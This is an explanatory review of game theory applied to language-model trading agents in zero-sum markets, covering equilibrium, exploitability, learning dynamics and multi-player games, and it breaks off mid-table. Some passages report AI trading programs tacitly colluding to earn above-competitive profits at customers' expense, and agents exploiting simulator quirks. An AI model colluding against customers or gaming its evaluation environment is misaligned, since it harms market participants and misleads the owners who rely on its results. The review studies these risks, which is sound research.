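# Language-model agents in zero-sum trading: do their strategies become stable, exploitable or collusive?

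## Zero-sum trading, equilibrium and exploitability

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text in reply to text. An LLM agent uses such a model to repeatedly read the state of a market or game and choose actions. In finance the actions are trades, and the agent works from instructions in ordinary prose, whereas older trading programs used fixed formulas. These agents began to appear around 2022. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies up to the end of September 2026. In 80 of them, researchers let a system make its own trading decisions and scored the results in a replay of past prices, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market.

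When a trading agent shares a market with other agents, they can react to what it does, which doesn't happen in a replay of past prices. A strategy that earns money today gives rivals a reason to change theirs, and it may lose money once they do. Studying how such agents behave over time, when they trade mainly with one another, draws on both the economics of markets and game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

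### When one trader's gain is another's loss

A zero-sum game is one in which the players' gains and losses add up to zero. The clearest financial example is a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else. *Derivatives Overview* (Heckinger and Mengle, 2013) describes a manufacturer and a dealer who agree on a price of $6,000 a ton for 1,000 tons of copper, three months ahead. If copper then stands at $6,500, the dealer pays the manufacturer $500,000. If it stands at $5,200, the manufacturer pays the dealer $800,000. At any price, one side receives what the other pays. Futures are standardised contracts of the same kind, traded on an exchange. A clearinghouse stands between buyers and sellers, but their positions still cancel out, apart from fees, which push the total below zero.

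Although the money sums to zero, neither side has necessarily made a mistake. The manufacturer needs copper anyway, and the contract fixes its total cost at $6,000 a ton. It may accept a small average loss in return for that certainty. *Trading and Electronic Markets* (Harris, 2015) lists other people who trade for reasons besides profit, such as savers who want to move money into the future and gamblers who want excitement. These traders matter because well-informed traders cannot profit from one another in a zero-sum game. Someone else has to be willing to lose, and economists often model that person as a noise trader, whose orders carry no information about what the asset is worth.

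Shares can make all their owners richer, but gains and losses measured against the market's return are zero-sum. Suppose a market has two companies, each worth $100, and one trader owns all of the first while another owns all of the second. If the first company rises 20% and the second 4%, both traders are richer. But the whole market has risen 12%, from $200 to $224, so one trader is 8 percentage points ahead of the market and the other is 8 points behind.

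Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, gave the general argument. A passive investor holds every security in the same proportion as the market does, and any other investor is active. Before costs, passive investors therefore earn the market return. The market return is also the weighted average of what the passive and active groups earn, so the average active dollar must earn it too, and one active investor can beat the market only if another falls short. After costs, the average active dollar earns less than the average passive one because active investors spend more on research and trading.

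In a footnote, Sharpe assumes that passive investors buy before the period starts and don't sell until it ends. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that real passive investors have to trade, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and enter and leave the indexes. When a share joins an index, the index funds all buy at once and push the price up, and an active investor who bought earlier sells to them at a profit. Active investors as a group can then beat passive ones before fees. Pedersen works for an investment firm, AQR, but his point is sound. Sharpe's arithmetic still holds for a fixed set of securities over a single period. Simulated markets for LLM agents usually have a fixed number of shares, so they fit that description far better than the New York Stock Exchange does.

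A market that pays dividends is not zero-sum in money. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) simulates a market in which each of 20 agents starts with 100 units of cash and 4 shares. Cash earns 5% a period, and a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal chances. Even if nobody trades, the group collects 100 units in interest and, on average, 56 in dividends in the first period. Trading doesn't change those totals, aside from a small bonus for accurate price forecasts, so it only moves wealth between agents. A share is worth 14, the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the 5% interest rate. An agent who sells one for 17 therefore gains 3 at the buyer's expense, so trading is zero-sum relative to the share's value, as in Sharpe's arithmetic.

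New money has a similar effect. When new buyers bid prices up, every earlier holder can show a gain, and gains and losses sum to zero only if the newcomers, who may be holding overpriced shares, are counted. Trade in ordinary goods is further from zero-sum. If a seller values a machine at $40 and a buyer values it at $100, any price in between leaves both better off. Their combined gain is $60, and the price determines how they split it.

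Ranking traders makes any trading game a zero-sum contest, since one trader can move up only if another moves down. In *LLM Knows Geometry Better than Algebra*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) call their simulated stock market, Agent Trading Arena, a zero-sum game, although its agents receive dividends and pay a daily charge on their wealth, so their gains and losses need not sum to zero. But the agent with the highest total return wins, so the competition to win is still zero-sum. This affects strategy, because an agent that cares only about its rank gains from hurting the leader even when doing so costs it money.

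### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to illustrate all the remaining ideas. The winner of a round takes 1 from the loser, and neither player gains or loses in a tie. A player can also use a mix, which assigns a probability to each move. The last two columns below show each move's average winnings against two different mixes.

| Move | vs rock | vs paper | vs scissors | vs the mix 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | vs one third each |
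|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. Against a player who picks rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, the best response is to play paper every round. If a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a round.

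A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third, and no strategy wins on average against that mix.

Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against a strategy, beyond what it could win against equilibrium play. For the rock-heavy mix it is 0.3. For "always paper" it is 1, because scissors then wins every round. So the best response to the rock-heavy mix is much more exploitable than the mix. Playing each move one third of the time is not exploitable, but on average it wins nothing from the rock-heavy player. A trader who departs from equilibrium to profit from another trader's habit takes a risk that depends on who else is in the market and how quickly they notice. Changing one's strategy to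 beat what rivals currently do is called counter-adaptation, and it gives the rivals a reason to change in turn.

Published exploitability figures are not always comparable. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, add up what both players could gain by deviating. If $A$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' mixes, the sum is

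$$\max_i (Aq)_i - \min_j (p^\top A)_j .$$

The first term is the most the first player could earn against $q$, and the second is the least $p$ could earn against any strategy. The difference is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching strategies, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, halve it to get the players' average gain. If both players use the rock-heavy mix, the sum is 0.6 and the average is 0.3. Nie and colleagues instead divide the sum by twice the gap between the largest and smallest payoffs, which here gives 0.15. They count a game as solved below 0.10, so this pair of mixes would not qualify.

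Changing the payoffs changes the equilibrium, sometimes in an unexpected direction. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper wins $x$ from rock instead of 1. At equilibrium, a player chooses scissors with probability $x/(2+x)$ and splits the rest evenly between rock and paper. Doubling paper's payoff to $x=2$ raises the share of scissors from a third to a half and lowers the share of paper from a third to a quarter. Market payoffs shift all the time with news and volatility, so an agent that plays exactly as it did last month may have become exploitable even if its rivals have learned nothing.

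### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who write about trading agents often say that a competitive market has no optimal strategy. That can mean that no single move is always best, that no equilibrium exists, or that one exists but learners fail to reach it.

Some zero-sum games have a move that is always best. Suppose two players each name a number from one to three, and the player with the higher number wins a dollar from the other. Naming three is never worse than naming anything else. Rock-paper-scissors has no such move, because every move loses to another. Ma and colleagues therefore claim a little too much when they write that the zero-sum structure rules out a universally optimal strategy in their arena. The conclusion may well hold there, but it depends on the particular rules of the market.

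Every two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of moves, including rock-paper-scissors, has an equilibrium if players may choose their moves at random. John von Neumann proved this in 1928 with the minimax theorem, and John Nash later extended the existence result to finite games with any number of players and any payoffs. Trading is a very large finite game when cash is limited, shares are whole, prices move in fixed steps and the number of rounds is fixed.

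In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player whatever the opponent does. That protection can fail with three or more players, as in a market with many traders. Equilibrium rules out only gains from one player changing strategy alone, so two players who change together may still take money from someone playing an equilibrium strategy.

Whether learners reach the equilibrium depends on how they behave over time, so neither the payoffs nor a proof that an equilibrium exists can settle it. Simple learners often circle the equilibrium because each one adjusts to what its rival has just been doing. But *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents who update their beliefs about opponents by Bayes' rule, and learn to respond well to those beliefs, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium in the situations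 that actually arise in an endlessly repeated game. Whether a given model meets these conditions has to be tested.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found that five models could work out the equilibrium strategy in a coin-matching game but failed to play it. The equilibrium for the model's side was to play heads 40% of the time and tails 60%, but some models chose tails nearly every time. An opponent who expects tails wins a dollar from such a player in nearly every round.

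### What an LLM trading agent consists of

Xia and colleagues divide these systems into perception, memory, reasoning and execution, and Ouyang and Sui's agents are an example. Each period, the model receives a prompt with the market rules, past prices and trading volumes, its own past trades, and its current cash and shares. Before trading, it must update two private text files, one for plans and one for lessons, and both go into the next period's prompt. It then forecasts the price for the current period and for two, five and ten periods ahead, and submits orders, each with a price and a quantity. The market collects all the orders and sets the single price at which the most shares change hands.

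An agent's standing instructions strongly affect how it trades. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told one agent, "You are a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies." The agent calculated that a share was worth $28 (a dividend of $1.40 divided by an interest rate of 5%), saw a market price of $29, and offered 1,000 shares at $29.50. Other agents were told to follow price trends or make markets. Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their instructions even when doing so lost them money. The study used models from early 2025, but it suggests that an agent could become exploitable for a reason that has little to do with skill. If the owner's prompt fixes the strategy, a rival who guesses the prompt can trade against that strategy until the owner changes the prompt.

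An agent's behaviour can change in two ways. In-context adaptation comes from the history or notes in the prompt and leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. It can happen between one trade and the next, but it lasts only while the relevant text stays in the prompt, so deleting the two files returns the agent to its original habits. Training changes the weights, either by imitation of good trading decisions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards profitable behaviour over many attempts. What an agent learns in training persists, including mistakes. Xia and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit quirks of its simulator and then fail in a real market.

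Adaptation through notes and adaptation through retraining also run at different speeds, which affects what an experiment can show. Twenty periods of trading between agents with frozen weights provides evidence about adaptation through notes, but very little about what the same agents would do if their owners retrained them every week on the results.

### Four ways the contest can turn out

Agents that trade together for long enough may settle on stable strategies that no rival can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time, in an unpredictable order.

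Agents may also settle on exploitable strategies that no current opponent exploits. Two players who always choose rock will tie forever, and their results will look as stable as an equilibrium, but a newcomer who plays paper will beat them every round. Stability is therefore poor evidence of equilibrium, and the real test is to introduce an opponent whose only aim is to beat the existing strategies. A computer can find the best such opponent exactly in a small game, but not in a sizeable market. A failed attack there may only mean that the attacker wasn't very good, though a successful one still proves that a strategy is exploitable.

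Strategies cycle when they keep moving around an equilibrium without settling on it. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, players might shift from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In trading records, cycling would appear as profits that pass from one kind of strategy to another and back, although luck can produce a similar pattern over a short period.

Collusion in a zero-sum game requires someone outside the colluding group to lose money. Two players alone have nothing to collude about, since whatever one gains the other loses. When there are also customers, market makers, who quote prices and take the other side of incoming orders, can all quote poor prices and share what the customers lose, without communicating. Lopez-Lira cites work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) in which trading programs trained by reinforcement learning earned more than they would have under competition,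 with no explicit coordination. Some did so through strategies triggered by price movements, which can punish a trader who stops colluding. Others did so through a bias in how they learned, which their own results kept confirming and which involves no threat of punishment. Profits can look similar in the two cases.

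## Theory: how learners behave in zero-sum games

If one player of rock-paper-scissors had to announce each move in advance, the other would pick the move that beats it and win 1 every round. Announcing first is no longer a disadvantage if the player announces only the probability of each move. A player who commits to choosing each move at random with probability one third breaks even on average, whatever the other player does.

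Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of moves. If $u(x,y)$ is the first player's average payoff when the players use the mixes $x$ and $y$, then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v .$$

Game theorists call $v$ the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. The first player has a mix of actions that earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, and the second has a mix that concedes at most $v$ on average. Any such pair of mixes is a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium gives the same average payoffs, and neither player needs to guess which one the other is playing.

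A player must know all the payoffs to calculate such a mix. A trader doesn't know what each possible order would earn against each combination of rivals' orders, so it has to learn from results, and the theorem doesn't establish where that learning leads.

### Regret and average play

Regret is the gap between what a player earned and what the best single move would have earned, if played every round against the same opposing moves. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, a survey of learning algorithms in markets, define it after $T$ rounds as

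$$R(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[ u_t(a) - u_t(m_t) \bigr],$$

where $u_t(a)$ is what move $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $m_t$ is the move the player made. Suppose an opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times. Paper in every round would have earned 30. A player who earned 12 has a regret of 18, or 0.18 a round.

A no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks to zero over time, whatever the opponent does. The algorithm may still lose money, but in the long run no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better.

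When two no-regret learners play each other, their average play approaches equilibrium, and the proof takes three lines. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be their average mixes, $g$ the first player's average winnings and $A$ the table of payoffs to that player. If the first player's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon_1$, no fixed move would have earned more than $g+\varepsilon_1$ against what the second player did, so $\max_i (A\bar y)_i \le g + \varepsilon_1$. By the same reasoning for the second player, $\min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j \ge g - \varepsilon_2$. Subtracting gives

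$$\max_i (A\bar y)_i - \min_j (\bar x^\top A)_j \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 .$$

The left side is the sum that Nie and colleagues use to measure exploitability, applied here to the players' average mixed strategies. As regret approaches zero, so does their exploitability.

This doesn't make either player safe at any particular moment. Someone who plays rock for a thousand rounds, then paper for a thousand, then scissors for a thousand has a perfect average mix, but a rival who works out the schedule wins every round. Rivals in a market likewise trade against an agent's current strategy, not its average over time.

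The result for averages also depends on fixed payoffs. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers games whose payoffs change on a regular schedule, as trading conditions do over a day or a week, while the equilibrium stays the same. Average play can fail to approach the equilibrium even in very simple games of this kind.

### One update, step by step

Multiplicative weights is a standard no-regret method. After each round, the learner multiplies the probability of each move by $e^{\eta \times \text{payoff}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the table below, a learner with $\eta = 0.5$ starts from the rock-heavy mix and plays a copy of itself.

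| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current share | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Payoff against the copy | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Multiplier | 0.951 | 1.162 | 0.905 |
| Share × multiplier | 0.476 | 0.349 | 0.181 |
| New share, after dividing by 1.005 | 0.473 | 0.347 | 0.180 |

The learner has shifted from rock to paper, as it should against a rock-heavy rival. But the copy has made the same shift, so both have moved slightly away from equilibrium. The product of the three shares is largest, at 1/27 or about 0.0370, when each move has a third, as at equilibrium, and it falls to zero as any move disappears. The update lowers the product from 0.0300 to about 0.0295.

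The product of the three probabilities falls after every update that starts anywhere except the equilibrium. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors against any mix add up to zero, so the three multipliers have a product of 1. Only the final division changes the product of the probabilities, because it divides each probability by the same number, 1.005 in this example. Away from the equilibrium, this divisor always exceeds 1, because a mix earns 0 on average against its own copy and the exponential function turns a positive payoff into a multiplier further from 1 than it does an equally large negative payoff.

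Near the equilibrium, the mix spirals outward. With a step size of 0.5, one lap takes about 22 updates and ends about two and a half times as far from the equilibrium as it began. With a step size of 0.05, a lap takes about 218 updates and ends only about 9% farther away. A smaller step size therefore reduces the drift but doesn't reverse it.

### Orbits, outward drift and chaos

If the steps become infinitely small, so that learning is continuous, the drift disappears. The product of the shares stays constant, and the learner in the example circles the equilibrium forever on a closed loop. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a more general result for a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. These methods favour the moves that have earned the most so far, with a penalty on extreme mixes. In any two-player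 zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every move, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, though from more complicated starting points it may never return exactly.

The proof combines two facts. First, a quantity analogous to the product of the shares stays constant, which keeps the path away from the edge. Second, the motion preserves volume, so a set of starting points can change shape but can't shrink onto an equilibrium. The cycling remains even if the two players use different penalties.

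Learners gradually stop playing moves that belong to no equilibrium, then cycle among the rest. They settle completely only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each player sticks to one move, as in a game where the player who names the highest number wins.

A learner can have low regret whether its strategy has settled or is still circling. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in continuous time, average regret is at most a constant divided by the time elapsed. For multiplicative weights with three moves and equal starting probabilities, the constant is ln 3, or about 1.1. By time 100, average regret is below 0.011, but the learner may be no closer to equilibrium than it was at the start.

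Real agents act in discrete rounds, which brings the drift back. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights moves away from equilibria that use every move and towards the boundary, where some moves have almost no probability. Cheung (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that this happens with any constant step size, however small. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) found in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* that it also happens when learners see only the moves their opponents actually make.

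Near the boundary, a learner plays one move almost all the time and then switches to the move that beats it. A rival with a good memory can easily exploit this pattern. Regret can still vanish, as *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proved for online gradient descent, a close relative of multiplicative weights, in games where each player has two moves.

Whether a rival can profit from the cycling depends on whether it can forecast the cycles. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two continuous learners in a version of rock-paper-scissors where one player gains $\varepsilon$ from a tie and the other loses $\varepsilon$. With ordinary ties ($\varepsilon = 0$), the paths were regular. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, three of the five starting points in their table led to chaos, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ four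 did. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, small differences between paths grew by about 5% per unit of time. At that rate, a 1% error in a forecaster's estimate of the players' mixed strategies would grow to 10% in about 47 units, or roughly four cycles.

The learners in that simulation earned the same on average as they would have at equilibrium, but their earnings varied more, so a cautious player would prefer the equilibrium. Sato and colleagues note that an opponent with even a crude ability to extrapolate could exploit the regular paths. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at equilibrium or in chaos, because opponents could exploit anything more predictable. This is unproven, but it is a sensible guess for a market where many traders look for patterns in each other's behaviour.

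Another of their results suggests that short experiments can mislead. When the two players' payoffs from a tie sum to less than zero, the players cycle through rock, paper and scissors, but they spend longer near each move with every cycle. To someone who watched briefly late in the game, they would appear to have settled.

These paths are orderly partly because the learners have perfect memory. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2003) simulated learners whose old experience fades, and found stable cycles, irregular bursts and chaos. An LLM agent that can fit only recent history into its prompt also forgets, though usually abruptly rather than gradually. Larger games add further possibilities. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) simulated a common model of human learning in randomly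 generated two-player games with many moves. Depending on the settings, play converged to one point, settled on one of a huge number of possible points, or became chaotic.

### Learners whose current play converges

Small changes to the update can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. Ordinary multiplicative weights uses the latest payoffs, while the optimistic version extrapolates from their last change by using twice the latest payoffs minus the previous ones.

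In the worked example, the payoffs after the first update are about −0.167 for rock, +0.293 for paper and −0.126 for scissors. Rock is now worse and scissors better because both players choose paper more often. The optimistic learner responds as if the payoffs were −0.233, +0.286 and −0.053, so it shifts away from rock faster and stops shifting away from scissors. The product of the shares rises from 0.0295 to 0.0299, whereas under the ordinary update it falls to 0.0290. Close to equilibrium, each lap under the optimistic rule ends less than 40% as far from it as it began.

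The extra-gradient method is similar. The learner takes a trial step, looks at the payoffs there, and then uses them to make its real move from the original position. Researchers have proved that the current play of both kinds of method converges in broad classes of two-player zero-sum games with fixed payoffs.

So the same game can settle or fail to settle, depending on the players' learning rules. But the proofs that play settles require both players to use a suitable rule, and a trader can't choose its rivals' rules. Nobody has written down the rule followed by an LLM agent that rewrites its own notes, so experiments are needed to find out whether it overshoots like the ordinary learner or anticipates like the optimistic one.

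### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Multiplicative weights adjusts a mix over a short list of moves, while training a neural network produces a whole new strategy each time. Even if each new strategy beats the last, the series may not add up to progress if the strategies are non-transitive, meaning that A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

Suppose three trading agents meet in pairs, with these average winnings per match for the agent in each row:

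| Agent | vs A | vs B | vs C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 | +2/3 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +2 | −1/3 |
| C | +1 | −2 | 0 | −1/3 |

Used as skill ratings, the averages predict that A beats B and C by 1 each, and that B and C tie. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves rock-paper-scissors for a stake of 2, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) proves that every game of this type splits into a cyclic part and a transitive part, of which ratings capture only the transitive part.

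Ratings can be a poor guide to which agent to use. The equilibrium of this small contest is to use A a third of the time, B a sixth and C half. C is tied for the lowest rating but is used most because it beats A, the highest-rated agent.

Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself. It suits the transitive part of a game, where an agent that beats its predecessor is better overall. In the cyclic part, self-play can repeat the same strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that starts with rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, because each move beats the one before.

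Keeping the old agents solves the problem in this case. Suppose each new agent trains against the equilibrium mix of all agents so far. Against rock alone, it learns paper. Between rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next agent learns scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, no new agent can beat it, and training stops. The result is a population and a mix over its members, because any single member can be beaten if used alone. Since a best agent may not exist, Balduzzi and colleagues aim instead to expand the range of strategies in the population. In one of their algorithms, each agent in the equilibrium mix trains mainly against opponents it already beats or ties, which makes it more specialised and the population more varied.

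The population must be larger when the cycles are longer. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) compares the strategies in games such as Go and StarCraft to an upright spinning top. Height is skill, and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where there are many ways to be moderately good, and narrows towards the tip, where there are few strategies. Cycles in the middle can be extremely long. Training improves skill if the population covers a whole cycle, but it can get stuck going round the cycle if the population is smaller.

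Some textbook games, such as rock-paper-scissors, don't have this shape because they have width but no height. Trading could resemble either kind of game. A beginner who ignores published prices loses to almost anyone, which suggests height. But contests between competent traders may depend mostly on guessing each other's habits, and more skill there might only mean having a newer counter to the strategies others currently use.

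Non-transitivity also limits what a test can establish. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) points out that results against one type of opponent can't show whether a strategy is strong or weak. An agent that beats the same three rivals for a month may have a strategy that counters theirs but loses to others.

### Three or more players

All the guarantees so far require two players. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails at once. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. The game is zero-sum, and it has an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a fair coin. Each player then breaks even on average, and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

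If two of the players always choose heads while the third keeps tossing its coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 2. It therefore loses 1 a round on average, and the other two gain 0.5 each, even though the third is still playing its equilibrium strategy. If it notices, it can avoid this loss by choosing heads too. But if the other two share a secret coin and both follow it, the third player loses 1 a round on average whatever it does. Two traders could share such a coin without sending messages, by both following any signal that the third ignores. Two agents that run the same model on the same data might react to such a signal in the same way.

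A player can have zero regret even while two others exploit it. With many players, Bichler and colleagues explain, no-regret learning leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which nobody would have done better by committing to one fixed move. The shared coin is an example. A partner who committed to heads would earn 0 instead of 0.5, and the third player would still lose 1 with either fixed move, so all three have zero regret. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because the inequality in the proof above forces average play towards a Nash equilibrium, but no such inequality exists for three players.

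Adding a player can also turn any game into a zero-sum game. Suppose two sellers each earn 3 if both keep prices high and 0 if both cut them. Add a third player who has no moves and always receives minus the sellers' total, which is −6 if both keep prices high and 0 if both cut them. The payoffs now sum to zero, but the sellers' choices have not changed. Three-player zero-sum games therefore include every difficulty of two-player games that are not zero-sum, such as several equilibria with different payoffs and opportunities to cooperate at someone else's expense. Knowing that a market is zero-sum is thus little help in predicting behavior unless the market has only two sides. In trading, the customers of a group of dealers can be in the third player's position.

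One family of many-player games keeps more of the two-player structure because each pair of connected players plays its own two-player zero-sum game, and a player's total payoff is the sum across its opponents. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the returning orbits also occur in these games, but *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) found that large classes of them have more than one equilibrium. Dealers who trade bilaterally come close to this description, but an exchange that combines all orders into one price does not, because what a buyer pays a seller also depends on everyone else's orders.

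### When markets of learning agents converge

Bichler and colleagues give conditions under which learners that repeatedly adjust their strategies towards higher profit will reach an equilibrium. In a game with finitely many moves, the equilibrium must be strict, meaning that any player who alone changes strategy earns less. Near a strict equilibrium, the players' combined adjustments always push play back towards it. The learners must also take small enough steps and face the same game every round.

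An equilibrium can't be strict if any player randomises between moves. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, rock, paper and scissors all earn 0 on average, so a player who drifts from equilibrium has no incentive to return. In matching pennies, a coin-matching game, the combined push towards equilibrium is zero, and a learner with a step size of 0.05 spirals away from it. These conditions therefore exclude the contests in which traders most need to be unpredictable.

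Learners aren't guaranteed to converge even when a strict equilibrium exists. If a game has two strict equilibria, which one they reach depends on where they start. Bichler and colleagues also add a move to matching pennies to construct a game that has a single strict equilibrium, but some learners still get stuck elsewhere.

Their example of two competing producers shows how easily the conditions can fail. Each producer picks a quantity between 0 and 1, production is free, and the price is 1 minus half the total. If the producers can choose any number in that range, learning leads both to two thirds. If they must choose from sevenths (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on), the game has three equilibria, and none is strict. For instance, when one producer supplies 5/7, the other earns the same from 4/7 as from 5/7, so learning is no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Exchanges also make traders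 quote in fixed steps, which help to guarantee that an equilibrium exists but can remove the guarantee that learners will find it.

LLM agents fit these assumptions badly. An agent with frozen weights doesn't adjust its strategy by small steps, because one new sentence in its notes can switch it from buying to selling. A model may also fail to play the equilibrium mix even when it can identify it, as Yang and Zhang found. The game also changes from round to round. In Ouyang and Sui's market, each trade changes the cash and shares that agents carry into the next period. The theory fits better when owners retrain agents by reinforcement learning on their profits, because training proceeds by small steps in a profitable direction. The theory then predicts that play will not settle in contests that call for mixing.

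### When reasoning agents converge

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for agents that keep updating their beliefs about opponents' strategies and learn to respond well to them. A strategy here is a complete plan for reacting to any history. If an agent never ruled out the strategies its opponents are really using, its forecasts become accurate along the path that play actually takes, and good responses to those forecasts bring play close to equilibrium.

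The argument still holds when the opponent keeps adapting, because the opponent's way of adapting is itself a fixed plan that the agent can learn. Because these agents forecast the opponent's reactions, they can converge where multiplicative weights, which only follows past payoffs, cycles.

The proof allows for the randomness of LLMs. Instead of weighing all its beliefs, an agent may sample one hypothesis about its opponent and respond to that. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the resulting loss is at most the probability that two independent samples would differ. An agent that is 80% sure of one hypothesis and 20% sure of another loses at most 0.32, and one that is 99% sure loses at most about 0.02. The loss from sampling therefore shrinks as evidence accumulates.

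But the theorem excludes rock-paper-scissors. It requires that at least one player can do as well with a single fixed move, known to its opponents, as with an unpredictable mix. In rock-paper-scissors, either player earns −1 with a known move and 0 with a mix. In any two-player zero-sum game, the condition means that at least one player must have a fixed move that secures the value of the game. The game of naming the highest number meets this condition, but games in which both players need to be unpredictable do not. The theorem therefore leaves open the case in which Sato and colleagues found circling and chaos.

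Its other assumptions are also demanding for a trading agent:

- The agent must see every move its opponents make. Ouyang and Sui's agents don't see who placed which order.
- Opponents must keep the same plan from the start. An owner who rewrites the prompt or installs a newer model in the middle of the game replaces the plan that everyone else was learning.
- The agent must update its beliefs consistently and act on them. Kang cites work by Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that models' decisions often don't match the probabilities they state.

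The theorem also sets no deadline. Agents "eventually" play close to equilibrium, and twenty periods may be far too few.

Kang tested the predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model that played copies of itself in five repeated games, none of them zero-sum. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. With reasoning switched off, the model ended on moves consistent with some equilibrium in every run of four games and in no run of the fifth. Kang then described one cooperative pattern in the prompt, told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it, and measured how often the agents followed it themselves. The plain model scored 0% in all five games, as did a version that first predicted the opponent's next move. A version that sampled a hypothesis and planned ahead scored at least 99.5%. When agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private results, that version scored between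 73% and 79%, while the other two never exceeded 15%.

The successful version chose its hypothesis from a short menu of strategies that Kang had written to suit each game, and a separate procedure simulated the possible replies and picked the best. So the experiment is good evidence that a system which meets the assumptions behaves as the theorem predicts, but weak evidence about a trading agent that works only from a prompt and its own notes. The successful version's best scores were for cooperation. Both sustained cooperation and sustained competition can be equilibria in a repeated game, so a proof that agents approach equilibrium doesn't show whether their customers will get a competitive price.

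## Theory: where trading profits come from and when traders can collude

Learning theory takes a game's payoffs as given. In a market, the payoffs come from other traders, so a strategy stays profitable only if someone keeps taking the other side and losing. Economists have worked out who these losing traders can be, how competition erodes profits, and when the winners can sustain weaker competition among themselves.

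### Why rational traders refuse to bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the growing season should use it to speculate in grain futures. They proved that, under certain conditions, nobody will take the other side of the trade.

The no-trade theorem assumes that traders dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, such as a farmer insuring a harvest. It also requires that everyone's acceptance of a trade be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, new private information leads to no trade. The only remaining motive is the hope of a favourable bet, and the other side's willingness to accept is evidence that the bet isn't favourable.

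Their worked example has five possible states of the world. It can be restated as a bet on a price, in which the second trader pays the first a dollar if the price rises and receives a dollar if it falls.

| State | Chance of this state and a rise | Chance of this state and a fall | What the first trader learns | What the second trader learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
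| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
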